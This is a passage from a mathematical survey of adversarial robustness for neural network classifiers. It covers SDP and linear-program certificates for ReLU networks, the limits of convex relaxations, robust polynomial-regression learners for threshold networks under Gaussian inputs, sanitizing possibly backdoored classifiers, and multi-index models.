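Awasthi and colleagues prove that the attack works when the SDP solution satisfies certain regularity conditions. They call this unsatisfactory because one can check the conditions only after solving the SDP, and they leave open whether some explicit property of the network could replace them. Dutta reports that the conditions held in practice.

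### The MNIST experiment of 2019

Awasthi and colleagues tested the SDP attack on the MNIST handwritten digits, using a two-layer network with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 10 outputs. They compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that helps the attacker most and moves back into the box whenever a step leaves it. Solving one SDP took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer, so they ran the SDP attack only on subsets of the images and targeted only the class with the second-highest output.

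| Radius δ | Images on which PGD had | SDP attack succeeded on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | succeeded | 297 of 300 |
| 0.3 | failed | 244 of 800 |
| 0.01 | succeeded | 138 of 138 |
| 0.01 | failed | 45 of 100 |

The network for δ = 0.3 was adversarially trained with PGD, which may partly explain why PGD missed so many attacks there. The 800 images were a random sample, but the 100 images in the last row were those with the smallest gap between the two highest outputs, so 45% overstates the success rate on all images where PGD had failed.

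To keep the rounded perturbations inside the box, Awasthi and colleagues solved the SDP at a much smaller radius, 0.07δ for δ = 0.3 and 0.2δ for δ = 0.01. In effect, they allowed a radius loss of about 14 in the first case and 5 in the second. A negative SDP value in the first case would certify an image only up to a radius of 0.021, so the 556 failures give little information about robustness at 0.3.

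In 2020 Croce and Hein combined several attacks, including a version of PGD that adapts its step size, into AutoAttack. It found more adversarial examples than the original evaluations had for almost all the published defences they tested. The 2019 comparison predates AutoAttack, so it does not show whether the SDP attack would still find examples that such a combination misses.

### Certificates that a network can train against

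A certificate only needs to bound g from above, and a bound that takes little compute can be included in the training objective. Two groups developed this idea for ReLU networks at about the same time.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bound the gradient of f. Wherever it exists, the gradient is Σ s_j v_j w_j, with s_j = 1 for active units and s_j = 0 for inactive ones. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size δ therefore changes f by at most

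δ · max ‖Σ s_j v_j w_j‖₁, over all s_j between 0 and 1.

This maximum is hard to compute, so they replace it with an SDP. Grothendieck's inequality applies here too, so this step loosens the bound by at most a factor of 1.79. The step before can loosen it more, because it allows activation patterns that no input near x produces. For the eight-unit network, the gradient bound is at least 4δ − 0.1, whose slope in δ is twice that of the bound from the SDP of Awasthi and colleagues.

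Because the bound does not depend on x, one SDP for each pair of classes works for all inputs. Its dual reduces to computing a largest eigenvalue, which is fast enough to repeat during training. On MNIST, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units trained in this way had an error of 4.2% on unperturbed images and a certified error of at most 35% under any attack at δ = 0.1.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use a linear program for each input. Over the box, the input t of a hidden unit ranges between two numbers ℓ and u, which the dual norm gives exactly for a two-layer network. If ℓ < 0 < u, the linear program replaces the equation a = σ(t) by the triangle

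a ≥ 0, a ≥ t and a ≤ u(t − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

For a resisting unit, only the two lower bounds matter, and together they are exact. For a unit that helps the attacker, the program uses the upper edge of the triangle, which exceeds the true output by at most −uℓ/(u − ℓ), with the maximum at t = 0. Units that stay active or stay inactive throughout the box cause no error.

Solving a linear program for every input and class would be too slow for training, but any feasible solution of the dual program also gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter compute such a solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on a dataset of human activities at δ = 0.05. Its error was 21.52% under a PGD attack, and the certified upper bound on its robust error was 21.90%. With ordinary training, these figures were 63.82% and 81.56%.

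Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, proposed a second SDP, which they solve separately for each input. It starts from the fact that a = σ(t) is equivalent to

a ≥ 0, a ≥ t and a(a − t) = 0,

and replaces the products by inner products of vectors. For a single unit this is looser than the triangle. With several units it can be much tighter, because the vectors for different units all depend on the same input vectors, whereas the linear program bounds each unit on its own.

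They prove a gap between the two relaxations for networks whose hidden weights are random signs and whose output weights are all 1, with x = 0 and δ = 1. The linear program has value at least kd/2, while the SDP has value at most of order k√d + d√k with high probability. For 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the linear program gives at least 196,000, and the proof bounds the SDP value by about 31,500. The true maximum is at least about 14,000, which the adversary can reach by setting each z_i to the sign of the total weight on input i.

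The table shows their results for two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 units, at δ = 0.1. The PGD column gives a lower bound on the robust error, and the other columns give certified upper bounds.

| Network trained on | PGD | Gradient SDP | Linear program | Per-input SDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient SDP | 15% | 35% | 97% | 20% |
| Linear program | 18% | 93% | 22% | 20% |

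The two trainable certificates are nearly useless on each other's networks, although both networks are fairly robust. For the linear program, this is because 75% of the hidden units can switch at a typical input in the first network, but only 20% in the second. Training against a certificate evidently makes a network both more robust and easier to certify with that certificate. The per-input SDP works on both networks but took around 25 minutes per example, compared with 5 for the linear program.

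It still misses some cases. On the eight-unit network, the per-input SDP and the linear program both have value 2δ − 0.1 at the origin, the same as the SDP of Awasthi and colleagues.

### When a relaxation is exact

The SDP relaxation is known to be exact only under narrow conditions. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies the per-input SDP for a modified attack, which looks for the nearest input whose hidden outputs lie within a tolerance θ of a chosen target. For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the SDP is exact if θ is small compared with the smallest coordinate of the target and the starting point is not too far away. Under these conditions, every unit must be active at any solution, so the ReLUs act as linear functions and the problem is already convex without the SDP.

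The SDP can be loose even in such a case. For a single unit with target 1, tolerance 0.75 and starting point −1, the nearest input with σ(x) within 0.75 of 1 is x = 0.25, at distance 1.25, but the SDP gives only about 1.15. The usual attack corresponds to letting θ grow without limit, and Zhang notes that the SDP is often loose in that limit.

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which a related relaxation, DeepSDP, is tight. When the inputs range over a box and the weight matrix is diagonal, the paper reduces the question of tightness to networks with a single unit. But with a diagonal matrix each unit depends only on its own input, so the adversary could treat the coordinates one at a time anyway.

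Relaxations that handle one unit at a time give inexact bounds even for very simple functions. The larger of two numbers in [0, 1] is max(x1, x2) = x2 + σ(x1 − x2), which is at most 1. The triangle relaxation allows σ(x1 − x2) to be as large as (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so at x1 = x2 = 1 the bound on the maximum is 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network for this function has exact bounds under any single-unit relaxation. A relaxation that bounds the unit jointly with x2 can add the constraint σ(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the bound to the correct value of 1.

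Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that treating many units jointly does not always solve the problem. In their example, the outputs (u1, u2) of the first hidden layer can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose minimum over the reachable outputs is 1. A layer-by-layer relaxation must replace the reachable set with a convex set, which includes (1, 1), so its lower bound is at most 0. Scaling the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. The result extends to relaxations that span any fixed fraction, less than one, of the layers, and all the proofs are formalized in Lean.

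This barrier arises only with a second hidden layer. In a two-layer network, the output is linear in the hidden units, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. A relaxation that describes the hull of all k hidden outputs jointly is therefore exact. However, that hull is hard to compute, since a method that did so efficiently for all two-layer networks would solve an NP-hard problem.

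Current exact verifiers combine relaxations with search. Branch-and-bound computes a bound and, if the bound is inconclusive, splits the problem into two cases according to whether some unit is active, then repeats the process on each. Mao and colleagues call branch-and-bound the most effective complete method at present. They also prove that bounding a layer's units jointly never needs more subproblems in the worst case than bounding them individually, and can need exponentially fewer, though each bound takes more computation.

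Recent work makes the bounds tighter or faster to compute. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brings some of the strength of SDPs to bound propagation, a fast method that passes linear bounds through a network. For ℓ2 perturbations, ordinary bound propagation replaces the ball with the box around it. *SDP-CROWN* uses the ball itself, which can tighten the bounds for a layer of n units by a factor of up to √n. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) speeds up verification by using linear constraints to shrink the region that the verifier has to search. These methods make more networks verifiable in practice, but their worst-case running time remains exponential.

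### Why the attack does not give a learner

The robust learner for quadratic networks relied on f(x) being linear in the polynomial's coefficients. A ReLU network's output is not linear in its hidden weights, and the set of networks that classify a given point correctly need not be convex.

Consider the one-input network σ(w_1 x) + σ(w_2 x) − 1/2. The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give |x| − 1/2, which classifies x = 1 as positive. Their midpoint (0, 0) gives the constant −1/2, which classifies x = 1 as negative. A cutting-plane method such as the ellipsoid learner could therefore discard good networks along with bad ones, even without perturbations. Awasthi and colleagues give this as the reason their framework does not extend directly to ReLU networks.

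If the hidden weights are fixed and only the output weights vary, the robust constraints become convex. The learner would then have the same radius loss as the attack, and there is no bound on that loss when output weights can have both signs. Convex training programs for wide networks fix the possible activation patterns instead of the weights.

Wong and Kolter, like Raghunathan and colleagues, run gradient descent on the certified bound. This is not guaranteed to find a robust network whenever one exists, but the certificate is valid for any network that training produces.

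## Threshold units with Gaussian inputs

A threshold unit's output is constant except where it jumps from 0 to 1, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, and gradient descent cannot use it. Robust learners for threshold networks therefore fit a polynomial to the labels and turn it into a classifier. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, and that perturbations are measured in Euclidean norm.

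Each unit in a two-layer threshold network is a halfspace, and the network's output depends only on which units are on. A network with k units is so a Boolean function of k halfspaces, meaning a rule that assigns +1 or −1 to each on/off pattern. The converse is false, because sgn(x1x2) is a Boolean function of two halfspaces that no two-layer threshold network of any size computes. Crossing the line x1 = 0 changes a network's value f by a fixed amount, which depends only on the units that switch there. But to compute sgn(x1x2), f would have to rise at this crossing when x2 is positive and fall when x2 is negative. A learner that competes with all Boolean functions of k halfspaces therefore competes with a larger class than the networks.

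### Boundary volume and surface area

The boundary volume of a classifier at radius δ is the probability that a random input has a point within distance δ that the classifier labels differently. An adversary succeeds only if the classifier already mislabels the input or the input lies within δ of the boundary, so robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume. It is also at least as large as either of them. With Gaussian inputs, every classifier that uses both labels has positive boundary volume. Data with both labels are therefore never robustly realizable, and the question becomes how small the boundary volume can be.

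For a halfspace with ‖w‖₂ = 1, an input is within δ of the boundary when |w·x + b| ≤ δ. Since w·x is a standard Gaussian variable, its density is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, and the probability is at most 0.8δ in every dimension. A perturbation that changes the answer of a threshold network must switch at least one unit. Adding up the k probabilities bounds the network's boundary volume by

2kδ/√(2π) ≈ 0.8kδ.

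For 5 units and δ = 0.01, the bound is just under 0.04. It is nearly attained when the k hyperplanes are parallel and close to the origin but more than 2δ apart. If x is more than δ away from each hyperplane, no allowed perturbation changes the output, so checking these distances is a simple way to certify robustness at x.

As δ shrinks to zero, the boundary volume divided by 2δ tends to the Gaussian surface area Γ of the boundary, at least for boundaries that are not too irregular. A halfspace has Γ of at most 0.4. Surface area describes only very small perturbations, because many tiny scattered regions with the opposite answer can add little surface area but make every input within δ of them vulnerable. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) therefore uses the boundary ratio K, the smallest number such that the boundary volume is at most Kδ at every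 radius δ.

The bound K ≤ 0.8k can be very loose. A network with output weights 1 and constant 1/2 − k is positive only if all k units are on, so it computes an intersection of k halfspaces. Lange and colleagues use an inequality of Nazarov to show that its boundary ratio K is only O(√log k). For Euclidean balls K is O(1), and for convex sets it is O(d^(1/4)).

### Polynomial regression

A small surface area also makes a classifier easy to learn. The standard algorithm is L1 polynomial regression, which Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio introduced in 2005. With labels y of 0 or 1, it finds the polynomial p of degree D that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| over the training examples, by solving a linear program over the polynomial's d^(O(D)) coefficients. It then predicts 1 where p(x) ≥ t, for some threshold t between 0 and 1.

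If p(x) = 0.7 and y = 1, thresholds above 0.7 misclassify x, and these are a fraction 0.3 of the total. In general this fraction is at most |p(x) − y|. A random threshold therefore has an expected error no larger than the regression loss, and the best threshold does at least as well. If every classifier in a class is within ε of some degree-D polynomial on average, the output has error at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest ordinary error in the class. This bound holds even if the labels do not come from a network.

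Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, give a short proof that such polynomials exist. The proof first replaces f(x) by its average over the noisy copies √(1 − s²)·x + s·Y, where Y is a fresh Gaussian vector. This changes the value much only near the boundary, so the average change is of order sΓ. The proof then expands the averaged function in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. Averaging multiplies the part of degree j by (1 − s²)^(j/2), so dropping all parts above degree D adds an error of about e^(−s²D/2). With s of order ε/Γ, both errors are at most ε/2 once D is of order Γ²·log(1/ε)/ε².

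With the constants from this proof, degree 4πΓ²·ln(1/ε)/ε² suffices when the labels are 0 and 1. For a halfspace and ε = 0.1, this degree is about 460. The bound from the older analysis by Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio has ε⁴ in the denominator instead of ε². For Boolean functions of k halfspaces, Γ is at most 0.4k, so regression runs in time d^(Õ(k²/ε²)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors.

Regression controls only the error, so its output can still be fragile. The sign of the polynomial x1x2⋯x100, for example, changes at 100 perpendicular hyperplanes. A random input is within 0.01 of at least one of them with probability 55%, compared with at most 0.8% for the boundary of a halfspace. If the labels are fair coin flips, every classifier has error 1/2, so the sign of this polynomial meets the accuracy guarantee as well as any halfspace does.

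### Correcting a fragile classifier

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, removed this weakness when the learner competes with halfspaces. They measure the effect of random noise rather than the worst perturbation. The local noise sensitivity at x is the probability that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10δ to every coordinate changes the answer. Its average for a halfspace is of order δ. They call a point isolated if its local noise sensitivity is very high, say above 0.8. A halfspace has no isolated points, since the noise leaves its answer unchanged with probability at least one half.

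Their algorithm first runs polynomial regression with two extra constraints, which limit the average noise sensitivity and the probability of isolated points. The first constraint is convex in the coefficients, and the algorithm replaces the second with a convex upper bound. It then rounds the polynomial to a classifier and applies a local corrector, which flips the answer at every isolated point.

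To see why flipping helps, consider a point x with local noise sensitivity below 0.1 and any z within δ of x. The noise is at least ten times as wide as the distance between them, so the probability of any event differs by at most 0.05 between the noisy copies of x and those of z. At least 85% of the noisy copies of z therefore have the same answer as x. If z itself has the other answer, it is isolated and the corrector flips it; otherwise the corrector leaves it alone. After correction, every point within δ of x has the same answer. The average noise sensitivity is O(δ + ε), so this can fail for at most ten times that fraction of inputs.

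Rounding at a random threshold satisfies the error bound and both noise bounds only on average, and there may be no single threshold that satisfies all three. Lange and Vasilyan find a weighted mixture of four thresholds that does. They then cut the space into four parallel strips in a random direction, with probabilities equal to the weights, and use one threshold in each strip. With high probability, the strips divide the misclassified points and the unprotected points in nearly the right proportions. A mixture of 1/ε² random thresholds would be simpler to find, but the borders between so many strips would add too much boundary.

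The algorithm runs in time d^(Õ(1/ε²)) and returns a hypothesis with error at most opt + O(ε) and boundary volume O(δ + ε). These guarantees hold for Gaussian inputs and, more generally, for subgaussian log-concave distributions with mean zero and identity covariance.

The corrector can fail even with two halfspaces. Suppose a network outputs +1 only on a band of width δ/100 between two parallel hyperplanes near the origin. Its boundary ratio is at most 1.6, so it is nearly as robust as a halfspace. But noise of standard deviation 10δ almost always moves a point out of the band, so every point in the band is isolated. The corrector therefore changes the band's label to −1, leaving a constant classifier. The band has probability about 0.004δ, so this error matters when the required accuracy ε is much smaller than δ. For such ε, any classifier within ε of this network also violates the isolation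 constraint.

### A coordinate for distance

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan removed the corrector in November 2026. Their learner competes with every classifier whose boundary ratio is at most K. They first observe that the classifier that outputs 1 where p ≥ t can change its output within the ball of radius δ around x only if t lies between the minimum and maximum of p on that ball. For a random t, the expected boundary volume is therefore at most the average gap between this minimum and maximum. Ideally, the regression would include a bound on this average gap, but computing the gap is NP-hard, even for polynomials of degree 4.

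They instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one more coordinate, a. The slice Q(x, 0) predicts the label, and the extra coordinate stands for distance. They require

‖∇_x Q(x, a)‖₂ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a for all x and a.

In words, Q rises at least as fast along the new coordinate as it can along any direction of the input. This condition implies that

Q(x, −δ) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, δ) for every y within δ of x.

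For the upper bound, we move in a straight line from (x, δ) to (y, 0), lowering a at speed 1. The input moves at speed at most 1, which raises Q at a rate of at most ‖∇_x Q‖₂. Lowering a decreases Q at least that fast, so Q cannot rise along the path, and Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, δ). A path from (x, −δ) to (y, 0) gives the lower bound in the same way. Evaluating Q at these two starting points therefore bounds the predictor on the entire ball without a search for the worst perturbation.

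For a halfspace with boundary x1 = 0, one can take Q(x, a) = g(x1 + a), where g is increasing. Both sides of the condition then equal the slope of g, and the certified range, from g(x1 − δ) to g(x1 + δ), is exactly the predictor's range on the ball.

The learner can fit such a Q without recovering the true distance to the boundary, about which the training labels contain no information. Any Q that satisfies the condition gives valid bounds, and the learner looks for one that makes them tight on average. The average of Q(x, δ) − Q(x, −δ) is linear in the coefficients of Q, and the gradient condition is convex in them. Lange and colleagues report that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed adding the coordinate.

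Only the proof that a good Q exists uses the true distance. Let f be a classifier with labels 0 and 1 and boundary ratio K. Let B(x, a) be the classifier obtained by moving the boundary of f outwards by a, so that the region labelled 1 grows, or inwards by |a| if a is negative. Then B(x, 0) = f(x), and the average of B(x, δ) − B(x, −δ) is the boundary volume of f, which is at most Kδ. Moving x by a distance r never raises B by more than increasing a by r does, which is the gradient condition for a discontinuous function.

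### Smoothing and degree

B is not a polynomial, so the proof smooths it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, in the new coordinate as well as the old ones, and drops the high-degree parts. Smoothing preserves the gradient condition and changes the predictor by O(Ks) on average, so s can be of order ε/K. Dropping the high-degree parts, however, can violate the condition at some points. The learner therefore allows a small violation and solves the following convex program, where P is the smoothed version of Q:

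minimize the average of |P(x, 0) − y|

subject to the average of P(x, δ) − P(x, −δ) being O(Kδ), and the average squared violation of the gradient condition by Q being at most β.

A further constraint bounds the size of the coefficients.

A small average violation could still hide large violations at a few points, which an adversary would look for. Smoothing excludes most of these. The noisy copies of two points within δ of each other overlap, so if the average squared violation around x is tiny, the smoothed violation is small throughout the ball around x. The price is a factor of e^(δ²/s²), which comes from an inequality known as a Harnack inequality. To compensate, β must be of order e^(−2δ²/s²) or smaller. Then, for all inputs outside a set of probability Kδ/4,

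P(x, −δ) − δ ≤ P(y, 0) ≤ P(x, δ) + δ for every y within δ of x.

Dropping parts above degree D creates a squared violation of about e^(−s²D/2), up to a factor of 1/s². Keeping this below β requires D of order δ²/s⁴, and the approximation itself requires about 1/s². Substituting s = ε/K gives

D = Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴δ²/ε⁴).

The first term is the degree that ordinary regression needs. The second comes from requiring robustness, and it is no larger than the first when δ ≤ ε/K.

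A random threshold now has expected error at most opt + O(ε) and expected boundary volume O(Kδ). By Markov's inequality, at least four-fifths of thresholds have both quantities within ten times their expectations. These bounds are enough if some classifier in the class fits the labels perfectly. In the agnostic case, a factor of ten on opt would be useless, so the learner mixes three thresholds and assigns them to parallel strips. A theorem about dividing several sets in fixed proportions with few cuts shows that at most 24 boundaries between strips are enough.

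For K ≥ 1 and δ ≤ 1/K, the algorithm finds a classifier with error at most opt + O(ε) and boundary volume O(Kδ), in time d^(Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴δ²/ε⁴)), where opt is the lowest error of any classifier with boundary ratio at most K. Setting ε = Kδ gives robust error at most opt + O(Kδ) in time d^(Õ(1/δ²)). This is weaker than the usual agnostic goal of coming within ε of the lowest robust error, because the O(Kδ) term remains even if the best classifier makes most of its mistakes near its boundary.

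The constant in O(Kδ) is also large. Each seam can add 0.8δ, so the seams alone contribute 19δ to the proof's bound. At δ = 0.01 this is 0.19, whereas a network with 5 threshold units has a boundary volume below 0.04.

### Running times and lower bounds

The table gives the resulting running times for two classes, alongside statistical query (SQ) lower bounds for agnostic learning. These lower bounds hold even when robustness is not required.

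| Class | K | Time for any δ | Time for δ ≤ ε/K | SQ lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | O(√log k) | d^(Õ(log k/ε⁴)) | d^(Õ(log k/ε²)) | d^(Ω(log k/log log k + 1/ε²)) |
| Boolean functions of k halfspaces | O(k) | d^(Õ(k²/ε⁴)) | d^(Õ(k²/ε²)) | d^(Ω(k²/ε²)) |

The last column gives the number of queries divided by the square of their tolerance. The bounds hold when ε is not too small compared with 1/d.

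The lower bound in the second row comes from a 2021 theorem by Diakonikolas, Kane, Pittas and Zarifis. Its hard classifiers depend on a single unknown direction u and change sign k times along it. No polynomial of degree below order k²/ε² approximates them well enough, and the theorem derives the query bound from this. A two-layer threshold network can compute these classifiers using k units with weight vector u, output weights alternating between 2 and −2, and c = −1, which gives the outputs −1, +1, −1 and so on. The lower bound therefore applies to the networks as well as to the larger class of Boolean functions.

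For small δ, robustness then increases the exponent by at most logarithmic factors for SQ algorithms. For larger δ, there is a gap between 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴. For intersections, *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2022) nearly matches the dependence on k, but the lower bound adds the terms for k and ε, while the upper bound multiplies them.

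A network of k threshold units can thus be learned robustly in time polynomial in d if k and ε are fixed, but the time is exponential in k². This is impractical even for small networks. With K = 4 (5 units) and ε = 0.1, K²/ε² is already 1,600 before constants and logarithms, and a polynomial of that degree in 10 inputs and the extra coordinate has more than 10²⁷ coefficients.

### Learning the halfspaces themselves

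A proper learner would not need any of these robustness constraints, since every Boolean function of k halfspaces has boundary volume of at most 0.8kδ. For a single halfspace, *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) gave the first such learner whose running time is polynomial in d for fixed ε. For k ≥ 2, exhaustive search was the only known method until Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, found an algorithm that runs in time

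d^(O(k²·log(1/ε)/ε²)) + (k/ε)^(O(k³/ε^2.5)).

This algorithm also fits a polynomial, but uses it only to find the directions the labels depend on, which it gets from the polynomial's gradient. The fit includes an extra term that penalizes variation in many directions, so the gradient is large on average in only a few. The algorithm then tries a fine grid of sets of k halfspaces whose weight vectors lie in the span of these few directions. For each set, it computes the best Boolean rule from fresh examples.

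For threshold units, this gives a stronger robustness guarantee than the November algorithm. The bound 0.8kδ has no hidden constant and holds at every radius at once, and the distances to the k hyperplanes certify individual inputs. The dependence on d is about the same. The output might not be a two-layer network, because the Boolean rule may be, for example, sgn(x1x2), but this does not affect the boundary volume. The November algorithm, however, avoids the second term in the running time, which grows with k³, and it competes with all classifiers of boundary ratio K, whose lowest error may be smaller. It also covers classes with no known efficient proper learner.

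### Other inputs, norms and units

Lange and colleagues note that without the Gaussian assumption, learning the class of all classifiers with boundary ratio K can take exponentially many examples. If the inputs are the codewords of an exponentially large error-correcting code, for example, they are far apart, so every labelling of them is robust, and the labels in a sample give no information about the others. Networks with k threshold units need only polynomially many examples, because their VC dimension is polynomial in k and d, but the efficient algorithm no longer applies without Gaussian inputs. Even for one unit, the distribution-free learner of Diakonikolas and colleagues takes time 2^(O(1/ρ²)) for inputs in the unit ball. Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so scaling them to fit in the ball gives ρ = δ/√d, and the learner takes time exponential in d/δ².

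Lange and colleagues extend their theorem to strongly log-concave distributions with mean zero and identity covariance, whose densities fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian of some fixed width. This is conditional on a polynomial approximation theorem that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026. The extension does not cover the uniform distribution on a cube, which is log-concave but not strongly so.

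ℓ∞ perturbations are much more harmful to these classifiers. A halfspace whose weights all have the same size has an ℓ∞ boundary volume of about 0.8δ√d when δ is small and its boundary passes through the origin. For 784 inputs, that is 28 times the Euclidean value. One could try to adapt the algorithm by replacing ‖∇_x Q‖₂ with the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, which would certify ℓ∞ balls. But the corners of such a ball are at distance δ√d, and the factor e^(δ²/s²) from smoothing would grow to about e^(dδ²/s²). The degree would then depend on d unless δ is of order 1/√d or smaller.

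ReLU networks are only partly covered, since the sign of f does not depend only on which units are active. If all the output weights are positive, f is the maximum of 2^k linear functions, one for each set of units. The region where f is negative is then an intersection of at most 2^k halfspaces, so K is O(√k), which is smaller than for threshold units. With p positive and q negative output weights, the region where f is nonnegative is a union of 2^p intersections of 2^q halfspaces each. Adding up their boundary volumes gives

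K = O(2^p·√(q + 1)),

and the same holds with p and q exchanged. The November theorem therefore gives a robust learner that is polynomial in d for every fixed k and ε, but its exponent can grow exponentially with the smaller of p and q.

Learning to ordinary accuracy avoids this exponential dependence. For independent Gaussian inputs X and Y, each ReLU switches at most twice along the closed curve cos(θ)·X + sin(θ)·Y. Between switches, f has the form A·cos(θ − φ) + C, which changes sign at most twice, so f changes sign at most 4k times along the curve. Two points on the curve separated by an angle θ are noisy copies of each other, and the sign of f differs between them with probability at most 2kθ/π. By the argument of Pesenti and colleagues, polynomial regression therefore learns the sign of a ReLU network in time d^(Õ(k²/ε²)). But the probability bound covers random noise, not the worst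 perturbation, so it does not bound K.

### Sanitizing a classifier

A user may already have a classifier and want to make it robust. *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications and cannot tell whether it is safe to deploy. The seller may have planted a backdoor, a secret pattern of tiny changes to the input that flips the classifier's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that such backdoors can be undetectable.

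In testable sanitization, an algorithm can query the supplied classifier at any point and draw samples from the input distribution. It must either reject the classifier or produce one that is close to it and has small boundary volume. If the supplied classifier has small boundary volume, the algorithm must accept. The algorithm needs no assumption on the distribution because it can query a classifier instead of having to learn one from labels.

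According to Lange and colleagues, if the supplied classifier has small boundary volume at radius δ, the sanitized classifier is guaranteed to have small boundary volume only at radius δ/√d. This loss in radius is analogous to γ = √d for an attack or a learner. It is unavoidable for general distributions, up to logarithmic factors.

For Gaussian inputs, the November learner can serve a similar purpose without reducing the radius. The user draws fresh Gaussian inputs, labels them with the untrusted classifier and trains a replacement on them. The replacement has boundary volume O(Kδ) at the full radius δ, even if the untrusted classifier contained many backdoors. If the untrusted classifier is close to one with boundary ratio K, the replacement also approximately preserves its answers.

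## Targets that depend on a few directions

The learners for threshold units fit a polynomial in all d coordinates, so the exponent of d in their running times grows with k and 1/ε. If the labels depend on the input only through a few directions, a learner can look for those directions first and then solve a problem whose size does not depend on d.

A multi-index model makes this assumption precise. It has m perpendicular unit vectors u_1, …, u_m, with m much smaller than d, and a link function g such that the average label at x is

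g(u_1·x, …, u_m·x).

A single-index model is the case m = 1. Every two-layer network with k hidden units is a multi-index model with at most k directions. The labels may now be any real numbers, and the robust squared risk of a predictor f is the average over examples of

max (f(x + z) − y)², over all z with ‖z‖₂ ≤ δ.

*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2025) studies how well two-layer networks can do by this measure when δ stays constant as d grows. An input has length about √d, but its projection u_1·x typically has size about 1, and a perturbation along u_1 changes that projection by the full δ.

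### Why the relevant directions are enough

Let s be the m relevant coordinates u_i·x, and let t be the coordinates of x in the remaining d − m directions. Assume that t is independent of s and y together, as it is for standard Gaussian inputs. Given any predictor f(s, t), let h(s) be its average over t. The central theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues is that the robust squared risk of h is at most that of f. The proof amounts to the following steps:

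1. Forbid the adversary facing f to change t. This can only lower the risk of f.
2. Make the adversary use the perturbation a of s that would be worst for h, given s and y. This can only lower the risk of f further.
3. Hold s and y fixed and average over t. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the average of (f(s + a, t) − y)² is at least (h(s + a) − y)². This step needs independence, since otherwise fixing s and y would change the distribution of t.
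4. Average over s and y. The right-hand side becomes the robust squared risk of h, because an adversary facing h gains nothing by changing t.

The best robust predictor therefore depends on the same m directions as the best ordinary one, though it may depend on them differently. Suppose y = u·x with standard Gaussian inputs, and the predictor is linear, w·x. The worst perturbation adds δ‖w‖₂ to the error |(w − u)·x|, so among all w of a given length, the one parallel to u is best. The optimal w equals u for δ up to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, shrinks to u/2 at δ = 1, and reaches zero at δ ≈ 1.25.

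### Ordinary training first, robust training second

The theorem suggests a two-phase learner. The first phase trains the hidden weights without perturbations until a fixed fraction of them lie close to the span of the u_i and cover it well. The second phase freezes these weights, draws the biases at random, and chooses the output weights with the lowest robust squared risk on fresh examples.

The number of hidden units and the number of examples in the second phase do not depend on d. When δ is constant, on the order of 1/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the best polynomial of fixed degree. Competing with general smooth predictors takes (1/ε)^(O(m)) examples, with a large exponent. Even for m = 1, the bound is about 10²² before constants and logarithms if the lowest possible risk is 1 and ε = 0.1.

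The second phase is a convex problem in the output weights, but evaluating its objective requires finding the worst perturbation of every example. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues do not analyse this computation, but they point out that if all the hidden weights lie in the relevant span, the learner can project the inputs onto it, and the adversary then searches only m dimensions. For ReLU units and constant m, listing the O(k^m) activation regions solves that search exactly. A standard convex method can use the resulting perturbations, so the whole second phase then takes polynomial time.

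Two complete results follow for Gaussian inputs, polynomial link functions and constant δ. For m = 1, the first phase uses an algorithm of Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu that takes two gradient steps on each example. The total number of examples is of order d/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors, or d/ε² if the lowest risk is at most ε. For larger constant m, the first phase is a single gradient step, which Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi analysed in 2022, and the total rises to d² + d/ε⁴. After the learner subtracts the mean and the linear part from the labels, the gradient for a hidden weight w is, up to noise, the target's average Hessian times w. This product always lies in the relevant span, and it can point in any direction within the span if the average Hessian has rank m.

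Both totals are for learners that compete with polynomials of fixed degree. The factor 1/ε⁴ multiplies d because a more accurate robust predictor requires more accurate estimates of the directions. Robust learning is therefore as easy as ordinary learning in its dependence on d, but its dependence on ε or δ may be worse.

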